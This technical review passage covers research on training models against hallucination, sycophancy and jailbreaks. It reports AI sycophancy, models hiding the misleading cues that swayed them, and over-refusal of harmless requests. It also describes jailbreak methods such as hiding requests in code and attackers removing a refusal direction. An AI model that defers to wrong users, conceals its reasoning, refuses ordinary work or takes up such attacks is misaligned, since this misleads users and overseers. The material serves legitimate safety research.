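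For Bunny, the picture loss and the anchor worked much better together than separately. Adding only the picture loss to DPO raised the score from 2.28 to 2.50, and adding only the anchor raised it to 2.36, but adding both raised it to 2.96. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO came from questions that wrongly assume something about the picture, where a model most needs to check it. The score on those questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On AMBER, the share of Bunny's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but the share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%.

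The results for descriptions conflicted. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that LLaVA invented objects in 49.0% of Object HalBench descriptions after DPO and 35.7% after mDPO. With Liu, Song and colleagues' data, DPO had the lowest rate, at 12.9%, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. They blame the captions used to build the training answers for overlooking fine detail, but DPO trained on the same answers, so the captions can't be the whole explanation.

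SymMPO reached 82.6% accuracy on AMBER's questions about objects, attributes and relations, compared with 71.3% for DPO. Accuracy was still 81.7% without the symmetric loss and 79.5% without the anchor, so either part alone seems to provide most of the gain.

### Noise, a crop or a different picture?

The corrupted picture should no longer support the correct answer but should otherwise look like the original. Random noise makes it hard to achieve both, because a picture with light noise still supports the answer, and heavy noise is easy to detect.

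The evidence for cropping is mixed. For mDPO, Wang, Zhou and colleagues got the best results from small random crops, apparently covering less than 20% of the picture. With these crops, 27.0% of the Bunny model's descriptions contained invented objects, compared with 33.7% for larger crops and 40.7% for unrelated pictures. Liu, Song and colleagues found that noisy, synthetic and similar pictures worked better than crops or black images. But their crops kept half the width and height, which could leave the table and the space around it in view. Black images are especially unsuitable for SymMPO, which requires a meaningful answer for the second picture.

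Removing the right part of the picture seems to matter more than removing a lot of it. Feng and colleagues make 30 copies of each picture, mask a random 9% of each copy, and keep the one with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original. LLaVA's MMHalBench score was 3.03 with these copies as negatives, 2.90 with black images, 2.69 with crops, 2.64 with 30% of the picture masked in random blocks, and 2.47 with rotated pictures.

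Deng, Zou and colleagues had an image editor change one detail of a photograph and keep the rest. The approach resembles that of Yang, Guo and colleagues, who removed expected objects to induce errors. Edited pictures had an average CLIP similarity score of 94.72 to the originals, compared with 72.88 for synthetic ones, and the edited pairs were harder for models to learn. Replacing synthetic pictures with edited ones raised mDPO's average over five benchmarks from 61.64 to 62.02 on one model and from 65.70 to 66.24 on another. Ordinary DPO, which doesn't compare pictures, also improved, by 0.08 and 1.11 points, so some of the benefit must have come from the new answers that went with the edits.

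A picture with one relevant fact changed is the best choice if a developer has the resources to edit and check such pictures. Cropping or masking out the relevant object is a substitute that takes less work. The case for random noise is weakest, although no study has compared all three with the same loss and carefully tuned settings for each.

### Masked pictures in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the same comparison without any preference pairs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to each question, a program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors from a model trained this way and traced 67% of them to misread pictures. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for answering differently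 when most of the picture is missing:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big]$$

Here *o* is an answer to the question *q*, *I* is the picture, and *I*_mask is a copy of the picture with some of its patches blacked out, typically 60%. The Kullback–Leibler term measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and γ is its weight.

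In the earlier example of completing "Next to the table there is", masking the photograph without a chair raises the probability of "a chair" from 0.30 to 0.80, and the term is 0.78. Masking the photograph with a chair raises it only from 0.70 to 0.80, and the term is 0.05. In the second case, the model could increase the term by giving "a chair" a lower probability when it sees the photograph, even though that answer is right. Because the term rewards any dependence on the picture, only the check on the final answer favours dependence that leads to the right answer.

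PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy from 58.78% with GRPO to 61.66%. About three-fifths of that gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The largest reported improvement, from 55.01% to 63.16%, was over a GRPO variant whose training had collapsed.

PAPO can collapse too. DPO's updates fade once the margin between two pictures is wide, but PAPO's Kullback–Leibler term has no upper limit. When Wang, Guo and colleagues raised γ from 0.02 to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.92% to 34.38%, below GRPO's 47.92%. A larger model collapsed at 0.02 and began to insert unrelated words into its reasoning. Fully black images sped up the collapse. As a model collapsed, its predictions became more random both with and without the mask, so the full method penalises randomness in both cases. This prevented collapse at moderate values of γ,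 but not at 0.04.

Later methods restrict how the model can create the difference. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026), a study of video models, treats the predictions for the altered video as fixed when computing each update, so the update does not directly reward making them worse. *CPPO* (2026) adds a second altered picture that keeps the relevant information and trains the model to respond to it as it does to the original. This consistency training discourages the model from reacting to every visible alteration.

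*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) and *PEAR* (2026) use the difference to decide how much credit each token gets for a correct answer. *PRPO* (2026) warns that a large difference can mean either that a token depends on the picture's content or that the model overreacts to small changes in the pixels. To tell these apart, it also adds noise too faint to hide anything and measures whether the predictions still change.

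## Does the method reduce sycophancy?

Training on induced errors can make a model less likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, but the results vary widely between models. In the main comparison, DPO gave the largest improvement on the smallest model and made the strongest model more sycophantic. Training a model to give the same answer with the suggestion as without it, using no rejected responses, worked more reliably.

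### How to induce a sycophantic answer

Suppose a model correctly answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. A developer can induce a sycophantic answer by adding a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think it's Sydney, but what do you think?" The developer can also let the model answer first and then reply with a message such as "That's wrong! Try again." If the model switches to Sydney, the developer has induced an error.

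The clean input is the question without the user's suggested answer, and the model's response to it can serve as the chosen response. That response may be wrong, but it can't be sycophantic, because the user has not yet expressed an opinion. The developer can therefore label the pair without knowing the correct answer. When the user instead pushes back on the model's first answer, that first answer can serve as the chosen response.

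Developers usually correct a hallucination by removing the condition that induced it and training on the clean picture. For sycophancy, they have to leave the user's suggestion in the training prompt, because the fault appears only when the user expresses an opinion. The rejected response is therefore the model's own answer to that same prompt.

### Three ways to train on the same questions

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared three training methods at Google DeepMind. They took multiple-choice questions from existing datasets and made a second version of each in which the user prefers a wrong option.

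- DPO uses the question with the suggestion as its input. The chosen response is the model's answer to the clean question, and the rejected response is its answer to the question with the suggestion.
- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method, uses the same input and the same chosen response but no rejected one. The model learns by imitation to answer "Canberra" despite the suggestion.
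- Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no responses. It trains the model's activations on the question with the suggestion to match those on the clean question.

The ACT loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{suggestion}}) - h_{\text{init},t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

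Here *h* is the activations at token *t* and layer *ℓ*. The first *h* comes from the model in training and the second from a frozen copy of the original. The average covers every layer but only the final tokens that both prompts share. If the user begins with "I like answer A, but what do you think?", the comparison starts after those words. Training became unstable when the team compared all positions.

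Before training, they tested whether matching activations could work at all. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on questions that included a wrong suggestion and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The share of questions on which it avoided the suggested answer rose from 49% to 86%. The ceiling is about 87%, because the model gets 39% of the questions wrong even without a suggestion. If those errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick any given one about 13% of the time.

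### Results on five models

Irpan and colleagues tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with a wrong suggestion added to each question. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the suggested answer. "Older answers" means the model was trained to imitate answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, had given to the training questions.

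| Model | Original | Older answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

BCT improved all five models. ACT did about as well, though its gain on Gemini 2.5 Flash is within the margin of error. DPO was the best method on Gemma 2 2B but the worst at resisting suggestions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose the suggested wrong answer on 27% of questions after DPO, up from 14%. Its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell only from 90.3% to 89.6%, so the model had kept its knowledge. Training it to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo instead cut that accuracy to 66.4%.

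BCT and DPO use the same prompts and chosen responses, so comparing them suggests what the rejected responses add. On four of the five models, DPO scored 7 to 16 points lower than BCT. The comparison is imperfect because imitation directly raises the probability of the chosen response, while DPO may not. Still, the result contrasts sharply with Context-DPO, the method for making models follow a supplied document, where DPO produced large gains and imitation almost none.

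Irpan and colleagues do not explain why DPO failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it may be because the original model was already good at resisting suggestions. In the table, DPO's gain tends to shrink as the original model's resistance improves, from 23 points on Gemma 2 2B to a loss of 13 on Gemini. A model that rarely gives in will usually answer "Canberra" with or without the suggestion, so both responses in most pairs contain the same answer. DPO can then separate them only by learning differences in wording. Making the rejected response less likely can also make the right answer less likely, an effect Razin and colleagues described as likelihood displacement.

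For the jailbreak data, the team kept only prompts on which the model's two responses differed in the relevant way, but they describe no such filter for sycophancy. Five models are too few to confirm this explanation. A developer could test it by removing the pairs in which both responses choose the same option.

ACT and BCT reach similar results through different internal changes. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the two sets of activations further apart, and ACT hardly raised the probability of the clean answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested two other internal targets, matching either the model's attention patterns or the activations inside its feed-forward layers. Both versions did substantially better than BCT on a held-out sycophancy test, averaged over five models.

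### When consistency training entrenches or hides the fault

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on the clean input. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models that were already sycophantic. They first fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user was always right in training, but the fine-tuned models confirmed wrong answers too. ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

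They argue that training reinforced a fault already present in the models' clean answers. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their example of a clean prompt, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no answer to agree with. The risk also seems to depend on earlier training. Across their consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama 3.1 models, which had not been trained as assistants, and barely changed in the versions trained as assistants.

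BCT can also make sycophancy harder to notice. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mentioned a misleading cue that had changed their answer. After BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B mentioned such cues much less often, even when the kind of cue was not in the training data. Training on clean prompts alone did not have this effect.

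The chosen response is probably the cause. The model wrote it without seeing any suggestion, so it never mentions one, and a model that imitates it learns to leave the suggestion out of its reasoning. DPO on the same pairs could have a similar effect. Rejected responses may refer to the user's opinion and chosen ones never do, so a model could lower the loss by dropping phrases such as "as you say" while still answering "Sydney". This is a prediction, since Imran and colleagues did not test DPO.

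They propose rewarding the model only for its final answers. Their method, rate matching, samples 128 responses to each version of a question and compares how often the model gives the suggested answer. For each response *i* to the version with the suggestion, the reward is

$$r_i = -(p_s - p_c)(T_i - p_s)$$

where *p_s* and *p_c* are the shares of responses that give the suggested answer with and without the suggestion, and *T_i* is 1 if response *i* gives it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. A response that gives the suggested answer then gets −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14, whatever its reasoning mentions. As the two shares converge, the rewards shrink to zero.

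In Llama, rate matching reduced sycophancy on cues absent from training as much as BCT did. It also reduced sycophancy on these cues in GPT-OSS, where BCT produced no average improvement. Both models mostly kept mentioning the cues that swayed them, though GPT-OSS did so less often for the kind of cue used in training.

### Sycophancy from pairs that do not show it

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when no response in the data is sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports this in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The experimenters used 1,000 questions that every model in the study answers correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training (DPO) and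 32% of the time after it.

Nearly half of the preference data followed the delta-learning recipe, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Training on this part alone raised the rate to at least 35%, while training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged raised it only to 21%.

The training data contain almost nothing that resembles the test. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and a search of these found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None of the 11 showed sycophantic agreement. A judging model found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the rejected one 89% of the time. Based on their content, the pairs should have taught the model to correct users.

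The experimenters instead measured how often the models that wrote the responses gave up a correct answer under pushback. The rate was 13.6% for Qwen3-32B and 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. Because DPO's ideal reward depends on the ratio of the chosen and rejected probabilities, they used the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' rates as a predictor. For this pair it is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1. Across 15 models trained on data from different pairs, the predictor accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

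Swapping the labels so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones cut the trained model's rate from 35% to 0.6%. The prompts and responses stayed the same, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

Larger models often gave in more, so the predictor might only measure a difference in size. A pair of OLMo 2 models helps separate the two, because the 7-billion-parameter model gave in more often than the 32-billion one (46% against 27%). As the predictor implies, the student gave in 17.9% of the time when the smaller model's responses were chosen and 11.9% when the larger model's were. But the predictor does not explain every result, since two Llama models with nearly equal rates (26% and 24%) still raised the student's rate from 12.5% to 21.9%.

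Training against rejected responses can change behavior that those responses don't show. Qwen3-0.6B almost never backs down under this kind of pushback. Its answers to ordinary questions don't reveal this, yet training against them made the student back down more. Training only on the chosen responses, including Qwen3-32B's, produced less than half of DPO's increase. The effect seems to come from small contributions by many pairs, since removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to sycophancy did not reduce it.

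Inducing errors in the model being trained avoids this difference between sources, but the inducing condition could still introduce other traits. For example, if a model writes more apologetically when it gives in to a user, training against those answers might make it less apologetic in general.

Swapping the labels is not a usable remedy. It lowered the student's accuracy on MMLU from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because the student often failed to give a readable answer. The student also still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option instead of just objecting. Using responses from a wider mix of models looks more promising. Tülu 3 trained on judged responses from many models, and its sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO, from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the experimenters replaced those responses with ones from the Qwen pair, the rate rose to 27.0%.

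Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, but that models learn to give up an answer under pushback mainly in later training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models had reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy scores before preference training began.

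### What remains inside the model

A model might agree that Sydney is Australia's capital because it does not detect the mistake, or it might detect the mistake and agree anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 208 attention heads responded strongly both to false statements and to users' false beliefs. Silencing them raised the sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

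Pandey then trained two models with DPO to see whether less sycophantic behaviour came with a change in this internal signal. The 1,000 preference pairs used prompts in which a user states an answer and asks whether it is right. The chosen response agreed if the user was right, and disagreed and gave the right answer if the user was wrong. The rejected response agreed when the user was wrong and disagreed when the user was right. A control run used the same prompts with shuffled preference labels, to show how DPO changes the activations when the labels are uninformative.

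On a small held-out set of 50 questions, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. Pandey also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to detect when a user's belief was wrong, then applied it to plain true and false statements. The table shows the probability that the probe ranked a random false statement above a random true one, where 0.5 is chance.

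| Model | Before training | After anti-sycophancy DPO | After DPO with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes are within 0.05, the margin Pandey set in advance as too small to matter. Behaviour changed a great deal, but the signal that a statement is false hardly changed. Pandey reports no sycophancy rate for the shuffled run, so it is a control only for the probe results.

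Pandey concludes that training masks the mechanism behind sycophancy without removing it. The probe results do not establish this. A model needs to detect a false belief to correct it, so we would expect the signal to remain whether training removed the mechanism or only masked it.

Another of Pandey's comparisons can be read in the same two ways. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate is 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model. Removing the direction associated with a user's false belief from the activations raised sycophancy by 27 points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one. Pandey interprets this as fragility, since the old behaviour is easy to restore. It could also mean that the newer model relies more on that direction when it disagrees with the user. Testing the trained models under unfamiliar kinds of pressure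 would help distinguish the two readings, but Pandey's tests don't include pushback after an answer.

### Does the model still accept valid corrections?

Most of these experiments can't detect overcorrection, because they measure only how often a model resists users who are wrong. In the tests by Irpan and colleagues, every suggestion was wrong, so a model that learned never to choose the option the user prefers would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject every correct suggestion.

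Imran and colleagues provide some evidence against this extreme. They found that cues moved the model away from the suggested option on far fewer questions than they moved it towards that option. But their cues, too, always pointed to wrong options, so the result does not show how the models treat a user who is right.

Even when it works as intended, BCT teaches a model to disregard the user's opinion, which is a fault when the user knows more than the model. DPO can go further. Let *p_c* be the model's original probabilities for its answers to the clean question, and *p_s* those for the question with the suggestion. Because the rejected responses come from the same prompt that DPO trains on, the formula for its ideal result becomes

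$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; p_c(y)^{1/\beta}\; p_s(y)^{1-1/\beta}$$

If β is 1, this is *p_c*, which is also BCT's target. With a smaller β, the model overshoots that target. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 on the clean question and 0.60 after the user suggests it, with all other answers together making up the rest. With β at 0.5, ideal training on such pairs would reduce the 0.60 to 0.11. The model would then be less likely to give the right answer when the user suggests it than when the user suggests nothing.

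Training only on wrong suggestions would not apply this penalty directly, but the model could still generalise the penalty to correct ones. Pandey tried to prevent this by including examples in which the user was right and agreement was the chosen response. The published results cover only users who were wrong, so they do not show whether this worked.

The pushback tests on OLMo 3 have a similar gap, because they use only questions that the model first answers correctly. A model could reach a sycophancy rate of 0.6% by weighing objections well or by ignoring them. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then disputes every answer, wrongly for those 70 and correctly for the other 30. A model that never changes its mind has a sycophancy rate of zero and finishes with 70 correct answers. A model that gives in to 10% of the wrong challenges and accepts 80% of the valid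 ones has a sycophancy rate of 10% but finishes with 87 correct answers.

Existing tests could measure how often a model gives up a right answer and how often it gives up a wrong answer for a right one. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that separates the two. Yao and colleagues had the user name the correct option in some prompts and a wrong one in others, and recorded how strongly the model favoured its own answer beforehand. When the objection named another option, most models trained beyond the base stage gave up answers they had strongly favoured nearly as often as answers they had weakly favoured. Training such a model to resist every objection would lower its sycophancy score without teaching it which objections should change its answer.

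## Does the method improve refusals?

Training against induced compliance makes a model much better at refusing disguised harmful requests, but also tends to make it refuse harmless requests more often. A developer could in principle correct this the same way, by inducing needless refusals and training against them. There is little direct evidence on whether this works, and most of what researchers know about reducing needless refusals comes from related methods.

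### Two opposite faults

A model can comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. In a preference pair that corrects the first fault, the refusal is the chosen response and compliance is the rejected one, while a pair that corrects the second has these labels reversed. A model trained on only one kind of pair may therefore improve on one fault and get worse on the other.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *OR-Bench*, a benchmark for the second fault, over-refusal, such as refusing to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. They had one model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones that still sound alarming. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless requests, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models refused.

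Among 32 models tested on the hard requests and on a separate set of harmful ones, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to 5.46% but left the model refusing 75.96% of harmless test requests.

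One reason is that models represent the two kinds of request similarly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' activations to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. The classifiers then labelled the harmless requests that models tend to refuse as harmful. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, connect this to training. When a model learns to refuse a request *x*, the change in its probability of refusing another request *x′* is roughly

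$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here *K* measures how similarly the two requests affect the model's parameters. If "How to kill a python process" has a high *K* with real threats of violence, training the model to refuse the threats will also make it more likely to refuse the programming question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces these mistaken refusals to the harmless parts of harmful requests, which come to trigger refusals wherever they appear.

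### Training against compliance with disguised requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. In the second half of their study, Irpan and colleagues used jailbreaks to induce errors. In each training example, the input is the disguised request, the chosen response is the model's refusal of the plain request, and the rejected response is its compliance with the disguised one. They kept only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

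They compared DPO with the two consistency methods from the sycophancy experiments, BCT (which here trains the model to imitate the refusal) and ACT (which trains it to match activations). The first number in each table cell is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and the second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered. Each is an average over two tests.

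| Model | Original | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | 11.8 / 76.3 | 9.5 / 79.8 | 19.4 / 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | 7.6 / 80.9 | 10.5 / 81.3 | 19.1 / 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 22.2 / 88.7 | 27.0 / 89.2 | 57.8 / 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 9.9 / 81.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 | 47.5 / 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 5.8 / 73.8 | 5.7 / 75.5 | 38.1 / 88.3 |

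DPO blocked more attacks than BCT on three of the five models, but it answered fewer harmless requests on all five. Most of those differences are small, and the two harmless tests contain only 86 and 105 requests. But Gemma 3 27B answered only 81.1% of harmless requests after DPO, compared with 91.2% after BCT. ACT blocked fewer attacks but reduced helpfulness little or not at all on the four Gemma models.

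DPO worked for refusals on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it had made the same model more sycophantic. It may have worked here because the filter ensured that every rejected response contained the fault.

The models lost helpfulness mainly on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. After DPO, Gemini answered 63.8% of these requests, down from 98.1%. On harmless requests that sound alarming, the rate fell from 89.5% to 83.7%. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar pattern. Every training prompt was a disguised harmful request with a refusal as the chosen response, so the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks disguised. Adding disguised harmless requests with helpful chosen responses to the training data should discourage this. Irpan and colleagues expected a suitable mix of data to reduce over-refusal, but they left it out to compare the methods in isolation.

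They also tried a method that trains only against the harmful responses, with no chosen ones, but could not get it to work well despite much tuning. The rejected responses seem to need to be paired with good alternatives.

These tests record whether a model refused, but not the quality of the refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) measured both in Hausa, using DPO pairs in which a refusal was preferred to compliance. After imitation training followed by DPO, the models refused every harmful test request and only 11% of harmless ones, but 94–95% of their refusals were of low quality. With imitation training alone, 32–45% of the responses to harmful requests were of medium or high quality. DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't specifically encourage fluent refusals.

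### Suppressing the refusal signal during training

Many jailbreaks work by getting a model past the first few words of its answer, where it would normally refuse. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching refusal. They replace it with two objectives, one of which trains the model to refuse even after it has begun an unsafe answer.

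Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, induce the fault inside the model. Their method, DeepRefusal, uses a direction in the model's activations that is strongly associated with refusing. Jailbreak prompts weaken the activations along this direction. During training, DeepRefusal suppresses the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and the model learns by imitation to refuse harmful requests anyway. Some examples also begin partway through a harmful answer, so the model has to switch to refusing. The suppression is turned off after training.

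DeepRefusal does not use rejected responses, so its results are not evidence about induced negatives. In DPO, the developer induces a bad answer and trains the model to avoid it, whereas in DeepRefusal the developer induces a bad internal state and trains the model to give a good answer in spite of it. The developer then doesn't need to collect disguises or worry about whether an induced answer is realistic, but the training will only help against attacks that act on the same internal signal.

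How strongly the signal is suppressed affects both faults. Xie and colleagues varied the probability of suppressing it in Llama 3 8B. The table below gives their results as percentages, and its middle three columns show how often different attacks succeeded.

| Suppression probability | Request hidden in code | Text found by automatic search | Refusal signal removed by attacker | Harmless requests refused |
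|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Up to 0.5, the model became much harder to attack, but over-refusal rose by 8.5 points. Above that, it gained almost no protection and refused many more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 for their main experiments.

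Some attacks still worked on other models trained with DeepRefusal. Mistral 7B complied with 73.5% of harmful requests hidden in code, down from 86.5%, so that attack may not depend much on the signal that DeepRefusal suppresses. Llama 2 7B complied with 36.9% of harmful requests when the attacker found and removed the refusal signal in the trained model.

The effect on over-refusal also varied by model. Compared with ordinary refusal training on the same data, DeepRefusal lowered over-refusal from 33.0% to 8.5% in Mistral and from 51.0% to 21.5% in Llama 2, but raised it from 20.0% to 30.5% in Gemma 7B. Xie and colleagues give no figures for the original models, so it is unclear whether over-refusal rose from its original level. The training data included 500 examples from the two benchmarks that supplied the harmless test requests. The test used different requests, but the results may look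 better than they would on requests from other sources.

### Drawing out needless refusals

In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) induce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with a system prompt that tells the model to refuse everything. Their method, AdaCD, is a form of contrastive decoding and involves no training.

AdaCD runs the model with and without the system prompt. At each of the first few tokens, it subtracts the ordinary run's scores *z* from those of the refusing run to find which tokens the prompt favours:

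$$\Delta P = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_{\text{refusing}} - z_{\text{ordinary}}\right)$$

At the published settings, AdaCD then adds this refusal signal to the model's predictions only if both runs have the same most likely token and the ordinary run is at least 90% as confident as the refusing run. Otherwise, it subtracts the signal. The idea is that a model is more confident when refusing harmful requests than when refusing harmless ones.

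In one example, a user asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Qwen3-8B was most likely to begin its answer with "I", the start of a refusal, and gave "Sure" a probability of 0.41%. After AdaCD subtracted the refusal signal, the probability of "I" fell to almost zero and that of "Sure" rose to 9.7%.

The table gives average refusal rates for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B.

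| Decoding | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.52% | 99.48% |
| Always subtract the refusal signal | 14.83% | 97.48% |
| Always add the refusal signal | 48.04% | 99.85% |
| AdaCD | 19.16% | 99.55% |

Always subtracting the signal gave the lowest over-refusal but let through about five times as many harmful requests. AdaCD avoided that increase by deciding case by case. However, the harmful requests were easy, since the original models already refused more than 99% of them. If a jailbreak makes a model uncertain about refusing, AdaCD's rule would subtract the refusal signal and make the model more likely to comply.

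The same system prompt could supply rejected responses for training. The model would refuse a harmless request under the prompt. The developer would then pair that refusal with a helpful answer and train on the pair without the prompt. Qi and colleagues did not try this. One risk is that a refusal written on instruction differs from the model's usual refusals, as with the harmful replies in RLCD.

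Steering is another possible way to induce errors. In *OPIUM* (2026), adding a refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of harmful requests from 32.50% to 14.06%, but it also cut the rate of full answers to harmless requests from 56.29% to 38.36%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together as steering gets stronger. This limits steering as a safety measure, but suggests that a refusal vector could produce needless refusals on demand.

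A developer may not need to induce refusals if enough harmless requests already trigger them. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for such requests automatically. The model's response to one of them is its actual default, so the developer needs only a helpful answer to complete the pair.

### Training on harmless requests that look harmful

Preference training can reduce over-refusal without making a model much less safe. In *POROver*, Karaman and colleagues (2024) lowered over-refusal from 45.2% to 15.0% while keeping safety comparable. In a 2025 version, they report that preference training also raised a measure of usefulness from 57.6% to 82.1%, again with comparable safety. POROver relies on answers from a stronger teacher model, so these results do not test induced refusals.

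Lu and colleagues' method, DCR, changes how the model represents requests before it learns to refuse any. Using 250 harmless requests that look harmful and 500 that are harmful, it trains the model to move the two groups' activations further apart at a middle layer, with all later layers frozen. The model then goes through ordinary safety training, where it imitates refusals of harmful requests. According to the earlier formula, lowering *K* between the two groups should stop refusals from spreading to the harmless requests.

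The table compares DCR with ordinary safety training and with a version of it that also trains on the same kind of harmless requests, paired with helpful answers. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless requests answered, averaged over four benchmarks. The second is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judging model rated safe. The averages leave out XSTest because DCR used its requests for training.

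| Model | Ordinary safety training | With harmless requests added | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5 / 72 | 77.5 / 77 | 88.3 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 / 95 | 77.5 / 95 | 88.0 / 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8 / 93 | 81.8 / 91 | 91.5 / 91 |

DCR raised the share of harmless requests answered by about 10 to 16 points, with little change in safety on the two larger models. Adding harmless examples to ordinary training had a much smaller effect. But with DCR, Llama's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 56% to 51%.

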